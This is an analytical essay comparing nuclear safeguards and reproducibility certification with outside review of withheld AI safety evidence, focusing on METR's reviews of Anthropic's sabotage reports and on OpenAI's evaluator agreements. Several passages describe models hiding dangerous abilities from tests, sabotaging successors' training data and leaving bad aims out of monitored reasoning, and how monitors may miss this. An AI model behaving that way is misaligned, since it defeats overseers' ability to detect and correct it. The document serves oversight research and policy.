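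Once a developer releases an AI model, thousands of people can test it and may find an ability that the reviewer missed. Outsiders have no such check on nuclear material. But they usually can't test the version of the model without safeguards, or a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Whether the comparison works for AI

The distinction between declared and undeclared material applies well to AI evaluation. An AI reviewer who never learns about one of the developer's internal models could mislead people in the same way as the conclusions about Iraq did. The reviewer could avoid this by writing "the models the developer declared to us" and claiming more only after looking for undeclared ones. Chips and their use leave records, so part of that search would be checking whether the records account for all the large training runs.

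The comparison is weaker for the claim that M is below T. Different inspectors can weigh eight kilograms of plutonium and get the same result, but there is no agreed measure of "meaningful help to a novice". Removing plutonium from a store creates a gap in the accounts, whereas copying M's weights leaves the original in place. M can also become more capable when a user attaches a new tool or finds a better prompt. The sampling formula doesn't help much either, because an evaluator has no complete list of the ways M might help somebody make a weapon, while inspectors know how many cans are in the store and what an empty one looks like.

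An AI reviewer could still estimate a detection probability by testing models whose abilities it already knows, including some that engineers have trained to hide a dangerous skill. If the reviewer caught nine out of ten of the models hiding a skill, readers would know roughly how much to trust a clean result. The estimate would be too high if M were better at hiding its abilities than those models.

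To reach its broader conclusion, the IAEA has to judge from many kinds of evidence whether a country is hiding nuclear material or activities, because inspectors can't measure material they don't know about. This is closer to an AI reviewer's problem than counting declared material is. But a secret enrichment plant needs buildings, electricity and specialised equipment, and it leaves particles that inspectors can find, while a skill that M hides during testing might leave no trace that a reviewer knows how to recognise.

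The Agency is also slow to give the broader conclusion. It withheld the conclusion for 2025 from 63 of the 138 countries that had accepted its strongest standard inspection rules, even though it has treaty rights of access and has inspected nuclear sites for decades. A reviewer who has had a few weeks with M, on terms the developer set, has much less basis for a conclusion.

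## Certifying that research on confidential data can be reproduced

Economists who check each other's papers usually ask whether the author's code, run on the author's data, produces the numbers in the paper. This is a much narrower question than the IAEA's, which is what a country may be hiding. It is still hard to answer when the data are tax returns, medical records or company accounts that readers can't obtain. The American Economic Association (AEA) checked 384 papers for its journals in 2025, and 62% of them used data with access restrictions, according to Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*. The AEA's team got private access for fewer than half of those, so it lacked the restricted data for about a third of all the papers.

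A paper can be retracted when reviewers cannot obtain the confidential data behind it. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19 that relied on data held by the company Surgisphere. As *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* recounts, independent reviewers tried to repeat the analysis, Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, and the authors asked for a retraction two weeks after publication.

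Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019), in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, proposed that a trusted third party with access to the data should rerun the analysis and certify that the results reproduce. Two of them, Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin, founded cascad, a French non-profit agency, to do this. Reproducibility here means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. This is the US National Academies' definition, which Vilhuber (2023) follows in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*. Replicability means getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question.

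### How cascad checks a paper

The author sends cascad the manuscript, the code for every table and figure, and a readme file. In its *Guidelines for authors* (2019), cascad asks for the software versions and instructions for running the programs. If the data are confidential, the author leaves them out and explains in the readme where they are and how to apply for access.

Many French researchers work with confidential records at CASD, a public data centre that holds material from the national statistics institute, the central bank and government ministries. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, a cascad employee accredited by France's statistical secrecy committee gets a temporary virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) containing the author's code and a copy of the raw records the author used. The machine is separate from the author's own workspace, so the code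 can't depend on a file or setting that the author forgot to mention.

The certifier recreates the author's software set-up, runs all the code, and compares the output with the manuscript, checking every number in the tables and the position of the curves and points in the figures. Pérignon says in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* that recreating the set-up is the hardest part, apart from getting access to the data. The certifier then writes a report on the steps, the problems and any discrepancies, and cascad and CASD archive the sealed environment, including the data.

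cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (2021) for a finance paper called *Non-Standard Errors* shows what the author receives. The first page names the paper and gives it a rating of RRR, or "perfectly reproducible". The report behind it covers 18 tables and five figures, with the original and reproduced versions of each, and specifies the computer and the version of Python that cascad used.

At CASD the process should take four weeks at most. cascad charges €500, and CASD charges €2,000 for the secure environment from a project's second certification onwards. By comparison, even the cheapest level of AI audit would cost an estimated $300,000 or more. cascad can charge so little partly because its certifiers only have to check whether two sets of numbers match.

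Take-up at CASD has been modest. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, while Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles that used CASD data. cascad puts a certificate in a public archive only if the results reproduce closely enough and the author agrees, so a paper without one may have failed or never been checked. Failure matters more when a journal orders the check, because the report goes to the journal's data editor, who decides whether to publish the paper or require another round of verification.

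### Outside replicators and signed records

When the AEA can't get the data for a paper, it looks for someone who already has them. The AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023) gives the example of SOEP, a German household survey. Users outside Europe get only a 95% sample, and Cornell, where the AEA's team works, had been unable to agree to the terms of use. So the team would ask a colleague in Europe to rerun the code.

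The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires a third-party replicator to have had no part in the research and to disclose any conflicts of interest. The replicator must work from the readme alone, without code or instructions from the author, and must report any help the author gave. These rules test the documentation as well as the code, since an author who helped could fill in missing steps from memory.

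The Bank of Portugal goes further and gives researchers no access to the real records. *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) describes how researchers write and test their code on an altered copy of the data, and the bank's staff then run the code on the real data.

Readers of a certificate still have to trust the certifier's account of the rerun. Vilhuber points out that they usually can't tell whether the author helped, whether the computer was connected to the internet, or whether the verifier changed the code. His TRACE project tries to make the rerun unnecessary by recording the original run:

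1. The computing system lists the files present before and after the run, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it exposes any later change to the file.
2. The system records the software, the timing and how isolated the run was.
3. The data's custodian removes the confidential files and releases the code and output.
4. The organisation that operates the system adds a cryptographic signature to the whole package.

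A reader who trusts that organisation can confirm, without seeing the data, that the listed code created the results. By signing, the organisation confirms only that it followed its process, so the analysis could still be wrong. The signature would also mean little if the signer wanted a particular result, so Vilhuber favours restricted-data centres, which have no stake in any one paper. A working version called SIVACOR is online, and he estimates that 20–40% of submissions to the AEA could use it.

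### How often reruns fail

Rerunning researchers' code often fails to reproduce their results. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,008 results from 168 research teams, which had all answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. cascad reran the teams' code on the same raw data and got exactly the same results only 52% of the time.

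The main obstacles were bugs, poor documentation and limited computing power. Skilled coders and teams that made more effort did better, while failures were more common with complex code, more technical questions and unusually high or low answers. Pérignon and colleagues found no apparent link between reproducibility and the researchers' seniority or peer reviewers' ratings, so an expert referee's good opinion was a poor guide to whether the code would work. The researchers were also far too confident that their own results would reproduce.

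Some of the mismatches were probably small. Menkveld, who co-authored the study, gives its failure rate as 29.1% in *Reproducible Science* (2023), so he presumably doesn't count every inexact match as a failure. The failure rate was 30.3% for papers that cascad checked for economics journals, including the AEA's. Vilhuber reports that 85% of the 110 economics and political science papers covered by Brodeur (2026) were reproducible. Those papers came from journals that require authors to share their code and data. Most of the journals also have a data editor who checks the code, which may explain the better result, though the papers weren't a random sample.

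Verifiers make mistakes too. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce one study of immigration and policy preferences. Even the teams with the original code matched the study's numbers to the second decimal place only 76.9% of the time, though 95.7% of their results matched the original's direction and statistical significance.

### What the certificate covers

Suppose a paper based on confidential company records reports that a tax cut raised employment by 4.2%, and a certifier confirms that the results reproduce. A reader might take this as support for any of three claims:

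1. The code yields the published number, 4.2%.
2. The data are genuine records of real companies.
3. The conclusion is right, and the tax cut did raise employment by about that much.

The certificate shows only that the code and data produce the reported result. In an earlier version of his article, Pérignon (2023) warns that verification is not an "all-risks insurance". The certifier doesn't check whether the code does what the paper claims, whether it contains typos, or whether the authors manipulated or invented the data. If the code counts some employees twice in the year after the tax cut, the certifier will run the same code and also get 4.2%. Results computed from invented data would reproduce just as reliably as results from real data.

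CASD's arrangement gives some protection against invented data, because the certifier gets the records from the data centre and not from the author. But a company may have filed false figures, and nobody at cascad would know.

Confirming that a number can be reproduced also falls well short of confirming the conclusion drawn from it. In *Non-Standard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses on the same sample. Differences in the teams' methods added about as much uncertainty as sampling error does, and this spread was only weakly related to whether their work was reproducible. Two teams could therefore reach contradictory answers and both have their results certified as reproducible.

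4TU.ResearchData, which offers reruns to Dutch researchers through *CODECHECK*, tells them that the service does not assess scientific correctness or code quality.

### Rerunning the test on M

A certifier could do the same job for an AI evaluation. Suppose the developer claims that M answered 116 of 200 questions correctly, or 58%, just below the 60% cutoff. The certifier gets the sealed questions from whoever wrote them, and a fixed version of M and the testing code from the developer. If the developer isn't supposed to see the questions, it can get its code working on dummy questions first, as researchers do at the Bank of Portugal. The certifier records a checksum of M's weights, runs the test and compares the score with the developer's claim.

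A match makes it very unlikely that the developer invented the score or miscopied it. Repeated reruns can also expose a developer that ran the test many times and published the lowest score. A developer can do this because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its score varies from run to run. Suppose M always gets 92 of the questions right, always gets 48 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Its average is 122 correct answers, or 61%, which is above the cutoff. The lowest of ten runs would typically be about 116. A single rerun would have about a one in four chance of also falling below the cutoff, but the average of twenty reruns would do so only about 1% of the time.

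Rerunning the evaluation wouldn't expose a developer that tried five sets of instructions for M and reported only the lowest score, because that score would reproduce. A TRACE record of the reported run wouldn't expose it either, since Vilhuber says the record can't confirm that the package is complete. To make the omission detectable, the developer would have to carry out every run on a system that an outsider controls and that numbers each run, so that a missing run would leave a gap in the sequence.

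The certificate also doesn't show whether the test was hard enough, whether the developer tried to bring out M's full abilities, or whether the questions were sound. If the answer key is wrong on ten questions, the certifier will mark M wrongly on the same ten. Customers may also be using a different model from the one tested. A certifier with access to the developer's servers could check whether the weights there have the same checksum as the tested weights, but the checksum wouldn't change if the developer gave M new tools or removed a filter.

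Uplift studies are harder to certify because the same novices can't repeat their first attempt in the laboratory. The certifier can only recalculate the results from the records. After investigators questioned some published studies of online experiments and journals retracted papers, Pérignon wants verifiers of such experiments to get the raw data from the platforms that collect them. For an uplift study on M, that would mean getting the records directly from the laboratory before the developer could edit them.

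### Random answers and retired models

Economists who use random numbers can usually make their results repeatable by fixing the "seed", the number a program uses to generate all its random choices. *failure modes*, an interactive guide to reproducibility problems, recommends setting seeds explicitly, once, at the start of the program. It also shows that Python can change the order of some lists between runs even when the code has no random step.

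Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce M's outputs exactly. The developer's interface might not let the certifier set a seed, and small rounding differences between chips can change a word and then everything after it. An exact match is therefore too strict a standard. As with the cutoff, the certifier and developer should agree before the first run on how many runs there will be and how far the average may differ from the published score.

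A developer may also retire M, and then an outsider who used it over the internet can't rerun the test. Vilhuber lists withdrawn commercial language models among the uses for TRACE, because a signed record would still show what existed when the test took place. An insurer in 2029 could use such a record to confirm that the 58% came from a particular version of M and a particular set of questions. But if the insurer thought the questions were too hard to be informative, the record wouldn't help, because it can't show how M would have done on different ones.

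The alternative is to keep M itself, much as cascad and CASD archive the data and code behind a certificate. Whoever stored the weights would have to protect them from theft for years, but a later reviewer could test M's abilities better, using methods that didn't exist when the developer released it.

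## How reviewers have attested to withheld AI evidence

Outsiders who have examined AI developers' withheld evidence have mostly worked more like journal referees than like cascad certifiers, who rerun an author's code and compare the numbers. These reviewers read the developer's written argument that a model is safe, ask to see the evidence behind it, and say publicly how far they agree. The best-documented examples come from METR, a non-profit evaluator.

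### The assurance checklist

An outsider can test a model for weeks without learning how the company trained it. If the model does badly, it may lack the skill, it may have learned during training to hide the skill, or the tester may have lacked a tool that the company's staff use. METR tries to rule out the last two explanations with an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that it asks the developer to confirm. It used one with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, and a similar one with Anthropic the same year.

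The questions for Anthropic are in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The list has ten assumptions, and the developer has to say whether it can confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Five of them, in paraphrase, are:

- Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently weaken the abilities that Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and AI research concern.
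- Anthropic knows of no reason why the model's written reasoning would be misleading. For example, training didn't penalise the model for writing about deception.
- Anthropic never saw the model try to do badly on tests, and ran monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.
- Anthropic has told METR everything that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

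The answers are the company's own claims, and an outside tester can't check most of them. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

### Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025

Anthropic's report argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning its successors' training data. The argument relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complicated tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

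Anthropic published the report with some passages removed. METR got the full text, an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the missing passages, using four criteria:

1. **Scope:** what kind of material is missing, and how much.
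2. **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any redaction bears on METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the passages were commercially sensitive or posed a risk of misuse. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they can see where it was removed and have METR's word that the redactions don't hide, for example, a failed safety test.

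A few of the redactions did bear on the conclusion. To argue that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Anthropic relied partly on an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into it, a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the figures secret and persuaded it to say publicly that it had shared them with METR. But METR couldn't directly verify the figures, so on this point readers have to trust Anthropic as well as METR.

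### An answer that changed

One item on the checklist concerned "training pressure" on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and monitors will miss them.

Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had asked for more detail in only five areas, which it chose because they mattered to its assessment. Since one of those five requests led to a correction, a reader might wonder whether the answers METR didn't pursue also needed correcting.

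METR still can't publish Anthropic's answers, but it disclosed that they confirmed some training pressure, because one of its main criticisms depended on this. METR thought that Opus 4 might keep bad aims out of its written reasoning by habit, without planning to conceal them, and that Anthropic's tests might then miss those aims. This concern slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report, but METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

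METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic appealed for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it finished the review, and that person's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the answers. If one employee in ten had known that an answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had a 10% chance of exposing it, and ten interviews about a 65% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, though, because people with something awkward to say might be more or less likely to come forward.

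Anthropic read METR's review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. The two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for leaked secrets and wouldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes.

Anthropic's own report changed a good deal. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Anthropic's final report is better, but readers can't tell how much of the improvement depended on METR's complaints.

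### Two versions of the March 2026 review

The next sabotage report METR reviewed was on Claude Opus 4.6. METR published separate reviews of the draft it received in February and the revision it received in March. It recommends the February review to readers because that review covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it.

The March version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), applies the same four criteria to five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving a reason for the redaction. METR accepted the reasons but suggested correcting one, because a passage Anthropic had removed for "public safety" also concerned the company's operational security. METR thought Anthropic could publish some of the information from another redacted passage with little downside. The redacted passages as a whole didn't greatly influence METR's conclusions.

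Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions in letters and messages, and METR didn't review whether each answer should have been in the report. The four criteria don't cover such omissions because they apply only to material that a developer wrote into its report and then removed. A developer that leaves an inconvenient fact out of the draft from the start has no redaction to mark or justify.

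METR labelled the criticisms that it had dropped or softened because of private information. One concerned Anthropic's scan of the model's training environments for any that rewarded seeking power. METR at first considered the lack of detail about the scan a significant issue. Anthropic then told METR more about the results, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR reduced the issue to a minor one and reported the 4% figure. Readers can therefore see roughly what changed METR's mind and judge whether the basic check was enough.

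Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it resembled Opus 4.5. METR reviewed confidential information about the changes in scale and training, including details that would interest a competitor, and ran its own tests. It replied that the two models might differ too much for this comparison to be very reassuring.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR said it would have been less confident overall if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

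### The right conclusion on inadequate evidence

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but it rejected Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

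The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Staff could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a particular danger level, and METR worried that this made them more likely to give answers that would rule the level out.

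Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. Five had initially given other answers, and the company had followed up with each of them. It then told METR in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR pointed out that the published summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. The error is small, but nobody outside Anthropic could have found it by reading the report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped the point from an updated version of the review. It again recommends that readers use the original.

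METR accepted the overall conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Anthropic hadn't marked any redactions for METR to judge in this section of its report. Yet the section relied substantially on unpublished material, such as internal tests, the survey itself, and the company's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving this material out was appropriate, but it compared the published summaries of the survey and the monitoring with what Anthropic had sent and found them generally consistent. METR itself saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees.

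### What a veto does to a published review

The review process was still a pilot, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review. Anthropic also had the right to check the text, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR was free to disclose any removals, but Anthropic made none. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

If a developer can veto a review but can't rewrite it, a favourable review is as reliable as it would have been without the veto, but the public doesn't hear about bad results. Anthropic let METR say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so readers would have noticed if no review had followed and could have treated the silence as bad news.

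It is harder to notice when a reviewer tones down a sentence so the developer won't use its veto. The May review is some evidence that METR did little of this, because it says outright that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

In all these reviews, METR relied on documents and answers from Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

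Anthropic described its own approach on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wrote that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Evaluators are to examine this information on the public's behalf, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those at the highest level have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is at this level. Six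 of its staff have company computers, office space, and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR has said its report will describe the limits on its work.

News reports differ on one of those limits. NDTV reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, whereas CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as subjects for redaction. The difference matters because METR cannot tell readers whether a redacted detail is important unless it has seen that detail.

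SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and in October was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. METR's *Updates* page lists its reviews of two other parts of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings (October 20) and on automated research (November 5). This division of work is reasonable, since METR had said in May that it lacked the expertise to look deeply into chemical, biological or cyber research.

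The division is awkward, however, for a claim like the one about M, that a model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Such a claim belongs in the chapter that SecureBio is reviewing, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

### A long private report and a short public one

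Earlier that year, OpenAI had given one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research access to internal code and documents. They worked at the company from July 21 to August 11 and interviewed about a dozen staff. Rein and Kaufman (2026) published an account of the exercise, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, on October 22.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some of their earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

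Publishing a long report for the company and a short one for everybody else resembles the SOC model. But readers of a SOC 3 report know what kind of material the auditor left out, because every SOC 3 report leaves out the same things. Suppose a reviewer of M wrote, "M is below T, but we could not test it with the planning tool", and the developer cut the second half of the sentence as commercially sensitive. Readers would know to ask about the cut if the public version marked it. If redactions were kept secret, they would see an unqualified statement and have no reason to suspect that the reviewer had qualified it.

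### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- **Apollo Research**, an AI safety evaluator, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
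- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It sets its own priorities within that one run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

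Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it (accountants would call this a representation) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

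This rule is sensible because engineers misremember things and a reviewer shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But it also reverses the purpose of METR's 2025 interview. METR interviewed an employee to check the company's answers, whereas Apollo may need the company to confirm what an employee says. If an engineer gives a true account but has no documents, Apollo can't include it in its report without OpenAI's agreement. Readers might learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but they would have to guess how serious it was.

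Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, and the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from the promise. Their complaint is partly about who controls a review, a wider problem than access.

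### Which premises the cases support

A reader who relies on any of these reviewers assumes that the reviewer saw enough evidence, used a method that could have detected the danger, would have reported bad news, and published a statement that matches its findings. The table compares how well each case supports these four assumptions.

| Case | What the reviewer could see | What the public gets | Who controls publication | Premises with some support |
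|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Agreement that risk is low; redactions justified and accurately marked | Anthropic checked for leaks and changed nothing | Saw enough, in part; statement matches findings |
| METR on sabotage, March 2026 | Full report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreement that risk is very low, with doubts about the tests | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR published reviews of both drafts | Saw enough, in part; statement matches findings |
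| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, summaries of follow-ups | Agreement that risk is very low, but not on Anthropic's evidence | Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it | Would report bad news; statement matches findings |
| SecureBio on chemical and biological weapons, under way in October 2026 | Material for a narrow investigation | A review, if Anthropic approves it | Anthropic | None from the terms alone |
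| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with exceptions | METR's own assessments | METR, subject to redactions it can dispute | Saw enough; would report bad news |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and about a dozen staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers couldn't disclose the redactions | Saw enough, for a narrow question |
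| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on staff statements | Saw enough, in part; would report bad news |

For the agreements that haven't yet produced a report, the last column describes only what the terms allow. The three published reviews at the top of the table only partly test the premise about bad news, because METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each. They show that METR will criticise a developer's reasoning in public and that Anthropic will allow it, but they don't show what either would do if METR concluded that a model was dangerous.

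The premise about method has the least support, so it isn't in the table. In its reviews of March and May 2026, METR doubted that the developer's evidence could settle the question, and it relied partly on the uneventful record of Opus 4.6 in public use. A reviewer has no such record before a model's release, or for a model used only inside the company.

Anthropic had some evidence about what its methods could catch. Engineers had deliberately trained a model to misbehave, and human and AI auditors had found the problem. METR gave this evidence limited weight in 2025 because the misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, while METR was worried about rarer or better hidden kinds. It recommended that Anthropic also test its monitors on deliberately misaligned models or on real incidents that people had identified.

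## What an attestation of secret AI evaluations must state

METR's reviews show what METR asked Anthropic for, what it received and where it disagreed, because METR and Anthropic chose to publish that much. Accountants have less choice, because ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, lists fifteen elements that every assurance report must contain. A reviewer of AI evaluations could start from that list, though it omits several facts that a reader of a statement about M would need.

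### The fifteen elements of an assurance report

Nine of the elements identify the people involved and the rules they followed. The report needs a title that marks it as an independent assurance report, an addressee, a signature, a date and the place where the reviewer practises. It must explain who is responsible for the claim, who took the measurements and who checked them. The reviewer must also state that it followed ISAE 3000, along with a quality-control standard and a code of ethics that covers independence.

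The other six elements concern the substance. The report identifies the claim and the level of assurance, the criteria, and any significant limits on how well the subject can be measured. If the criteria serve a special purpose, the report warns that the result may not suit other purposes. It then summarizes the work and gives the conclusion.

The IAASB also has rules about wording. Saying that the work was "performed by reference to" the standard may mislead readers into thinking that the reviewer followed it. The report must separate its conclusion from recommendations and background. If it mentions an outside expert, it must not imply that the expert takes over some of the reviewer's responsibility. The IAASB considers this misunderstanding more likely in short reports. For example, readers of a one-line statement that a reviewer had assessed M "with a leading virologist" might assume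 that the virologist endorsed the result.

Some useful contents are optional. ICAEW's *Elements of an assurance report* (2018) suggests that a limited-assurance reviewer list some procedures it did not perform but a fuller engagement would normally include. The reviewer may also restrict who can use the report and disclaim liability to everyone else.

ISAE 3000 doesn't require the report to disclose the fee, the developer's power to stop publication, or the written assurances the reviewer relied on. Accountants can leave out some of this because they share a code of ethics and rules about missing evidence. AI reviewers have no common rules that a reader can rely on, so the attestation itself must state these facts.

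### Thirteen items for an AI attestation

The table adapts the accountants' list to claims like the one about M.

| Item | What to state | The reader's mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | The exact version, and which filters and refusals were active | Assuming that the tested model is the one on sale |
| Claim and threshold | The developer's claim, word for word, and the danger level it refers to | Taking a claim about biology to mean that M is safe in general |
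| Criteria | The rule for deciding, who wrote it and when | Assuming that an outside body set the pass mark |
| Scope and exclusions | Risks, tools and models that the reviewer left out, with reasons | Assuming that whatever the reviewer didn't test also passed |
| Access | What the reviewer could run, read and ask, and for how long | Assuming that the reviewer could see everything |
| Test method and effort | Who ran the tests, with what tools, attempts and hours | Mistaking a half-hearted test for a weak model |
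| Dates | When testing began and ended, and when the reviewer signed | Applying an old result to a changed model |
| Representations | Each assurance the reviewer relied on, and whether it checked it | Crediting the reviewer with checking something the developer merely asserted |
| Redactions | The subject of each cut, who asked for it, and whether it matters | Taking an edited text for a complete one |
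| Payment and publication rights | The fee, other ties, and any power to edit or block | Assuming that a bad result would have appeared |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable or limited, for each conclusion | Reading "we found nothing" as "there is nothing" |
| Conclusion and dissent | The conclusion, and any reviewer's disagreement with it | Assuming that the reviewers were unanimous |
| Events that end validity | Changes after which readers should stop relying on the statement | Relying on it indefinitely |

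### Which model, and which kind of claim

An attestation must identify the model more precisely than by its product name. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives an example of good reporting in which the developer lists two timestamped versions, a near-final one without safeguards and a final one with them. The developer also confirms that the final version is identical to the public one.

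McCaslin and colleagues note that the version of a model without safeguards sometimes scores lower than the version with them, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also damages its abilities. A reviewer who tested only the version of M without safeguards could therefore underestimate M, and a reader who knew which version the reviewer had used could allow for this.

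OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to say which of three kinds of claim they are testing. A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. A safeguard claim is about how well a model's protections resist attack, and a comparative claim is about how models rank under equal conditions. If a report says only that a model gave no dangerous answers, readers can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or its filters blocked the answers. The difference matters to an insurer because someone may later find a way around the filters.

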